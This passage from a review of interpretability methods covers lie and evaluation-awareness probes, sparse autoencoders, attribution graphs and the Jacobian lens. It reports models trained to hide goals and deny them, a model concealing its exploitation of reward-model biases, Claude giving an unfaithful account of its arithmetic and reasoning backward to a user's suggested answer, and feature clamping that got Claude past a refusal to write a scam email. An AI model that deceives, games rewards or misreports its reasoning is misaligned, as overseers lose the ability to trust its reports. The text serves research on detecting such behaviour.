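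Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether similar probes detect a prompt's purpose or just its layout. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real user requests, matching the two sets for length. When she rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions, the probe labeled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test prompt written in a conversational style. A probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and layout mislabeled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and identified all the conversational tests. But she evaluated it on new examples from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize the sources. The model was also smaller than the one in the 2025 study, and the probe was different, so the result casts doubt on the earlier interpretation but doesn't directly refute it.

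Knowing the true label doesn't guarantee a good probe either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a specially trained model would produce a particular marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below chance on a different one.

### Probes for lies

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar problems with deception. They had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and while playing characters such as a flat-earther. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. At first, true and false answers followed different instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting the role-play. The researchers then placed both kinds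 of answer after the same role-play instruction. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table shows AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Correct answer breaks formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
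| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score near zero means the probe ranks almost every wrong answer as more truthful than the right one. Most of the older probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, because models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions. The last row shows the researchers' own probe, whose training data included cases where obeying meant giving a false answer. Its perfect score in the final column is therefore unsurprising, and the 0.976 is better evidence of transfer. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but only 0.171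 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction.

More varied training data can help probes transfer to lies that a reader couldn't catch. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether the model contradicted something already established. They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another. On five of the eight versions, the probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. On the other three, the AUROC was 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63.

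The researchers also compared the probes with a form of self-report. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how likely it was to say "no" rather than "yes". Self-report did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. It requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its activations, so here the probe revealed little beyond what questioning the model could.

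One of the eight versions promoted a fictional company only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. With those instructions, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the instructions described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that role. An auditor who tested the model only with the free-user instructions would have missed the goal.

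Even a probe that catches 94% of lies would be difficult to use if lies were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag 1,998 honest answers, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct.

### Low cost and fixed questions

Probes are still attractive as a first check because they take so little computation. A yes-or-no linear probe on an activation of 10,000 numbers, which the model has already computed, needs only 10,000 multiplications. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a probe for high-stakes conversations that rivaled specially trained language models with up to a million times less computation.

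A probe's possible outputs are also limited. The Othello probe assigns one of three labels to each square, so anyone can find its mistakes by comparing the labels with the actual board. It can't produce a plausible but unsupported explanation of why the network made a move, as a tool that writes sentences can. But it produces labels for any activation, including one from an untrained network, and a name like "deception probe" may be broader than its training examples justify.

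The main limit of a probe is that it detects only the property its labels describe. Linear probes trained on labels for black and white missed the board position, even though the network represented it in a form linear probes could read. Nanda and colleagues later had to train another probe to find that Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move flipped. To look for a new property, a user has to collect new labels or use a different tool, such as an activation oracle, which takes questions in ordinary language. A user can't collect labels for a hidden goal that nobody has thought of.

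## Sparse autoencoders: a dictionary of features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a model's saved activations. It learns a large dictionary of feature directions, and any given activation is approximately the sum of a few of them. Someone works out what each direction stands for only after training, so an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

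### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

An SAE works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths z, with one strength for each dictionary entry, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz.

Training sets E, b and D. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually with a length of one, and the ReLU keeps every strength at zero or above. (Most SAEs also add a constant offset.) The dictionary usually has many more entries than h has numbers, so there are many ways to rebuild the same activation. The training loss favors the ones that use few entries:

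L = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose the dictionary for the three-number network has four entries: "French" (0.6, 0.8, 0), "legal text" (0.6, 0, 0.8), "date" (1, 0, 0) and "formal" (0, 0, 1). A French contract with two units of "French" and one of "legal text" has the activation (1.8, 1.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, three possible descriptions of this activation score as follows.

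| Strengths (French, legal, date, formal) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | (1.8, 1.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (2, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 1.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The first two are equally accurate, so the penalty favors the one with fewer features. The third uses even fewer features but loses too much of the activation.

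The encoder has to find good strengths in a single pass. Simple dot products would give 2.36 for French and 1.72 for legal text because the two directions overlap, so the encoder's weights and thresholds have to correct for the interference. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. For an activation that is just two units of French, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.95. If λ were 1, it would be lowest at 1.5, and any feature weaker than 0.5 would be left out of the description.

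### Naming the features

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so training produces numbered entries without labels. Labeling them is a separate job, and language models now do most of it. The usual method comes from a 2023 project at OpenAI by Bills and colleagues, who applied it to neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They collected the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and asked GPT-4 to briefly describe what the passages had in common. A second model, the simulator, then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a text. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Other researchers later used the same procedure for SAE features.

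According to Feldhus and Kopf, only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that the simulator made poor predictions. A high score may partly reflect the simulator's ability to spot patterns. The descriptions also change with the prompt and the model that writes them, and they tend to be too broad.

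Even a label that predicts a feature's activity well may name the wrong property. Suppose a feature is active on French text, and we score labels on 100 passages, half of them French. If 48 of the French passages and one of the English ones contain accented letters, the label "accented letters" is right 97 times out of 100. Testing the label on French without accents, or on English sentences containing the word "café", would expose the mistake, but only if someone thinks that the feature might be responding to French instead.

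Looking at more passages cannot show what the feature does. A feature that is active on French text might help the model choose French words or guess where the user lives, or it might have no effect on the output. It could be active on the same passages in each case, so the label "French text" would get the same score. The score therefore supports an identifying claim at most. To support a characterizing claim, researchers have to change the feature and watch the output.

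### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream about halfway through the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. The researchers then steered the model by clamping the feature, holding it at a fixed strength whatever the input. When they clamped it at ten times its highest observed value, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. When they clamped a feature for scam emails, Claude wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. Clamping a feature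 for errors in code led Claude to predict an error message for code that had no bug.

These results are better evidence than a label score because they connect the features to behavior. But ordinary text probably never activates a feature at ten times its normal maximum. Clamping at that level shows what a direction can make the model do and is weaker evidence of what the feature contributes at its usual strength.

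The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. A model may therefore represent a concept that has no entry in the dictionary.

### Faults in the dictionary

Some entries are dead, meaning they are almost never active. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, about 2% of the entries in the smallest SAE were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million working entries out of 34 million. Better training greatly reduces the share of dead entries. Later in 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported only 7% in a 16-million-entry SAE for GPT-4.

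Other entries are duplicates or near-duplicates. The penalty does little to prevent them, because it is the same for one entry with a strength of 2 as for two identical entries with a strength of 1 each. A larger dictionary also tends to split concepts into narrower ones. Claude's smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. None of these is obviously the right number, so the count depends as much on the size of the dictionary as on the model.

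Absorption is a bigger problem for anyone using a feature as an alarm. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024, using features for the first letters of words. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each present with a strength of 1 whenever the input is "short". Two separate entries would add 2λ to the sparsity penalty. If the "short" entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a strength of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors leaving "starts with S" off for this word. The feature looks reliable on almost every example but misses some cases for no visible reason.

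Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights between runs. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. A feature that appears in only one run may still track something real, but it is hard to argue that these dictionaries list the model's own basic units.

SAEs also fail to rebuild part of each activation. Researchers can measure the effect of this error by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and letting the model continue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts, estimated that doing this at one layer usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Common ways of reporting the error make it look much smaller. Suppose a model's prediction loss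 is 2.0, rises to 12 when researchers set the activation to zero, and is 2.5 with the SAE. The SAE has then "recovered" 95% of the loss, but for a language model, going from 2.0 to 2.5 is a severe drop in performance. Leo Gao basically agreed with Bushnaq. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also agreed, but warned that the conversion to training computation is hard to do accurately.

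### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to make any activation readable. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had given them a lower priority. For months, the team had judged its SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what an SAE could be trusted to do when its error was lower but still not zero.

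The team learned more from tasks with a measurable result. It had expected a probe built from a few SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs also performed poorly when researchers used them to make models unlearn information. At Anthropic, researchers trying to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested got their best results from a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from SAE features.

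Google DeepMind now recommends starting with the simplest method, such as a prompt or a probe, and adding complexity only when that fails. Its team has stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. It does not rule out that others might achieve one, but it sees no sign that the SAEs' approximation error is going away. It also notes that networks can compensate for a removed part, which makes the results of an intervention harder to interpret. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components, has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift over the past year toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

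SAEs remain useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. They helped reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and that models sometimes plan ahead. They also helped auditors uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. In each case researchers used the SAE to form a hypothesis they could then check by other means. If the target is already known, Google DeepMind thinks building a dataset for that target is better.

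A second use is searching large collections of text. Google DeepMind cites Jiang and colleagues, who ran an open model over several chatbots' responses, compared the responses using SAE features, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. Researchers can similarly use a method called HypotheSAEs to identify properties of a text that may be associated with an outcome. The dictionary's faults matter less here because researchers can check a proposed pattern against the texts. SAEs also contribute to other tools. Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainer models on SAE features and their labels in 2026, and attribution graphs rely on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs.

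### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts together to save space. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading and that researchers can study most neurons directly. Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence while at OpenAI.

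Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were also broadly readable. Smaller networks used coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape common to both.

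Cammarata thinks most of the remaining puzzles come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think they were unrelated.

In early checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction counts as a pole.) In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and measure have all changed since then. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations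 one counts and on what qualifies as "one thing", and advises against relying on the exact number.

The essay drew much attention and some sharp criticism, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it much changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

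Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how very many neurons together produce the model's behavior. Potts's first objection carries less weight than it did in October, because Goodfire has since published more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP units on each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these units, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They call the effect modest, but Bushnaq's point about SAEs applies here too, since a small rise in loss can be equivalent to undoing a large amount of training.

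AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text will usually be about something else. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Unlike a correlation score, this test gives more weight to the activations that affect the output. Tigges and colleagues also trace which other neurons drive each one and which use its result, because the text that activates a neuron can be misleading on its own. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the labeling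 tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

The companion paper makes a narrower claim than the essay's title. It accepts that some neurons have several unrelated functions, and its figures on how few neurons matter come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining a single token would involve more neurons in a larger model, and would also require an account of how they work together.

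## Attribution graphs: how Claude added two numbers and how it said it did

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active while a model processed one prompt, with arrows estimating how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025, along with graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. One graph is for the sum 36 + 59. The researchers also asked Claude how it had added the numbers, so there is both a graph and a self-report for the same calculation.

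### Two routes to 95

In the graph by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the calculation splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. It runs from a feature for "add something near 57" to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for "the sum is near 92". Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the two results together settle the answer. (There is also a path of intermediate precision.)

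The feature for the pair "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explain why the model needs such entries. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If it receives the two numbers x and y separately, its total input has the form u(x) + v(y), and

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

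A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both pairs on the left. But if both pass the threshold, so must at least one pair on the right, and those pairs add up to 4 and 6. The model therefore can't get from the separate numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step.

When the researchers asked Claude to explain briefly how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as taught in school. This account is partly right, because the graph contains a step that combines 6 and 9, but the graph shows no carrying. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same addition features as before, so the different wording of the question doesn't explain the mismatch.

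### From features to arrows

An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, so it can list the features at one layer without showing how they produce those at the next. A transcoder has a similar dictionary but predicts the output of an MLP layer from its input. Researchers can then put it in place of the MLP and follow the calculation through features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

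a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ), ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ,

where JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training balances accuracy against sparsity. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

A model with all its MLPs swapped out in this way is called a replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors by adding "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the original model's values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that one prompt.

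With those parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of s and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The arrows into t add up to its total input. Suppose "ends in 6" has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to the "6 and 9" feature, and "ends in 9" has a strength of 1.5 and a connection of 0.6. The arrows are then 0.8 and 0.9. If the threshold is 1.2, neither is enough alone, but together they supply 1.7 and the feature becomes active.

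Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains only 20% less of the behavior. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, for example putting several features about Texas in one "Texas" box.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested the addition graph by suppressing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but it now ended in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but Claude answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

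The "6 and 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Claude had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The best-known test uses the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude could have memorized the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" to promote "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude continued with something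 that wasn't a capital.

The researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They took the "California" features from a second graph, built for the same question about Oakland. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of swap as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the check doesn't depend on the explanation being right. The answer came from Claude, not the copy, so a badly mistaken graph would probably have predicted effects that didn't appear. Šekrst and Geld add that the manipulated features still belonged to the transcoder.

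Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Claude's output because some of the other effects they measured are weaker evidence. They held features at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer matched the graph automatically. They also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

### What the graphs miss

Without the error corrections, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the prompts. The tests left out the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude, the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. In one example graph, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest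 to error nodes.

The copy may also reach the right output through different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the copy and to the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a forum post, describes a toy model in which the sparsity penalty encouraged the transcoder to represent a calculation of several steps as a sum of single steps. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. If transcoders usually distort calculations in this way, a graph with an intermediate step, like "Texas", is more credible than one that shows an answer coming straight from the prompt.

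*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a replacement model should be able to explain the original's behavior on its own, not just match the output of each MLP. It also reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which gives some support to the idea that researchers could work with neurons directly.

The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one part of a text rather than another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. When a text about visiting Aunt Sally breaks off at a later "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph similarly shows Claude copying the letter of the right answer, but not how it identified that answer as right.

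Labels can be wrong too. Based on examples of ordinary text, the researchers at first thought the "6 and 9" feature represented a sum ending in 5. They could correct this by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete set of cases for checking a feature related to deception or refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. A trained person can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and work out the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing it may take longer. The researchers warn that failing to find a problem with these graphs would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

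### Automating the reading

Since then, researchers have tried to automate the labeling and grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by their activity on related prompts that a language model writes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from a model's own neurons and groups those with similar causes and effects. On the Dallas question, it found a "Dallas Texas" group in Llama 3.1 8B without human help. Removing the group cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

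Arora and colleagues also compared labels written by language models with an expert's, scoring each label by how well another model could use it to predict a group's behavior. The models and the expert did about equally well at describing what activates a group (0.774 and 0.779), but the models did better at describing its effect on the output (0.812 against 0.648). The models had an advantage because their scores are for the best of 20 attempts at each label.

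*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a simpler method. GPT-5 mini sorted the features in a graph into groups based on descriptions of them. This cost about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the system found the intermediate state or country 97 times. Suppressing those groups made the correct answer less likely.

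At these prices, researchers can search for mechanisms that nobody suspected. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and had a language model pick ten graphs for people to inspect, two of which were interesting. In one, a passage said a highway "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". On arithmetic, though, the system's labels were too coarse to show the known structure, so it would not have replaced the experts who worked out the graph for 36 + 59.

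### What one sum shows about self-report

Claude's explanation was fluent, reached the right answer and described a method that works, so a reader could check every step without discovering that Claude had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the explanation and the actual method differ because models learn to explain addition by imitating explanations in their training text, but learn to add through a separate process. If so, a model could get better at arithmetic without describing its method more accurately.

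The graph doesn't show how Claude produced the explanation, because the researchers traced back from "95" rather than from the explanation's words. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a self-explanation is a separate computation, which may never use the state behind the original answer, or may use it without mentioning it. Both possibilities can produce the same text, so telling them apart requires tracing or changing the states that lead to the explanation.

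Other graphs in the same paper show that whether Claude's written reasoning matches how it got the answer depends on the task. In one example, a user asked Claude for help with a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423 and suggested a final answer of 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, and the graph shows Claude working backward from 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning changed to reach it. In a similar problem with the square root of 64, Claude worked out 8 whatever the user suggested, so its written reasoning did reflect how it got the answer.

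Graphs can also reveal an influence that a model has learned to hide. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in the model that represented these biases and was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. One of the biases favored adding a rhyme about the task to the end of a poem. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew about the goal, which made the features much easier to recognize.

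Self-reports can still be informative despite the addition example. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. For the best-performing models, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions. Some explanations failed badly. For example, when asked which pedestrians a car should hit, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an explanation that did not match its choice when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

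An explanation can help with such predictions without describing the mechanism. Claude's account of carrying the 1 correctly predicts that it will answer 95, and would also predict the answer to any other sum that Claude gets right. It fails only on questions about the internal steps, such as what happens when someone suppresses "ends in 6". The account is also a characterizing claim about a skill that training text explains many times in one standard way, so it is a poor guide to how often Claude would be wrong about which concept is active, or about a task with no textbook explanation to imitate.

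## The Jacobian lens: words a model is disposed to say

Attribution graphs are slow to read and test. A quicker kind of readout turns a single activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced one, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to know which of its internal states Claude could put into words if asked, and what the other states do.

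### The logit lens

The J-lens corrects a simpler tool, the logit lens. In its last step, a model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, to get a score (a logit) for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from a middle layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in early ones, because it assumes that every layer stores a concept in the same way as the final layer.

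In a modified version of the three-number network, an early layer stores "French" in the third number, and a later layer adds 0.8 times the third number to the second. The last step still reads the lead of "chien" over "dog" from the second number. For the early activation (0, 0, 2), the logit lens therefore shows no lead for "chien", although the later layer will give it a lead of 1.6.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, shows the same problem in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens listed words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers and showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

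### Averaging over a thousand prompts

To build the J-lens, researchers measure what the later layers do with an activation. If they nudge one number at layer ℓ and token position t, the final activation shifts slightly at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these shifts per unit of nudge. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

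J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t.

The lens then applies this matrix before the usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

In the three-number network, J turns (0, 0, 2) into (0, 1.6, 2), so the Jacobian lens shows the lead of 1.6 that the logit lens missed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers measured shifts at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Once they have J, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

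Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. Moving an activation in the direction of this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one prompt. Suppose that in one prompt, the model must answer "yes" if a passage is in French. Strengthening the French direction makes "yes" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would connect the direction with "yes". If the effect is 1 in this prompt and 0 in 999 others, the average is 0.001. Averaging should shrink the effect on the word "French" less, because a model representing French might use that word in many contexts.

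Including later positions also helps. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it recalls basketball at the word "Jordan", even though the text may never mention sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. Nanda notes that versions of the lens limited to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

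The tuned lens, an earlier correction to the logit lens, trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the next word better than the J-lens does, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one question that Claude answered with "red" after working out "Mars", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. Nanda explains that training teaches the map what later layers usually compute from a state, whereas the J-lens relies on nudges too small to trigger that computation.

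### Counting to five

When the researchers gave Claude the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", it simply counted to five. The J-lens's list of words included words about counting, and then "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" were also near the top of the list. In the last few layers, the list switched to whatever token Claude was about to write.

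A reader can check "halfway" against Claude's actual place in the count. "Consciousness" is harder to interpret. It is good evidence that Claude represented the topic raised in the prompt, but it doesn't show that Claude was examining its own states.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has numbers, so an activation can be written as a sum of J-lens vectors in many ways, as with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space is the set of all activations that these sums can produce. The sum closest to a given activation is its J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

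In the middle layers, about 25 vectors were typically active at once. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would. Variance measures only how much the activations vary, so, as *J-Space* points out, this doesn't mean the J-space holds 10% of the model's information.

The number of separate ideas is also smaller than 25, because several vectors may stand for related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer.

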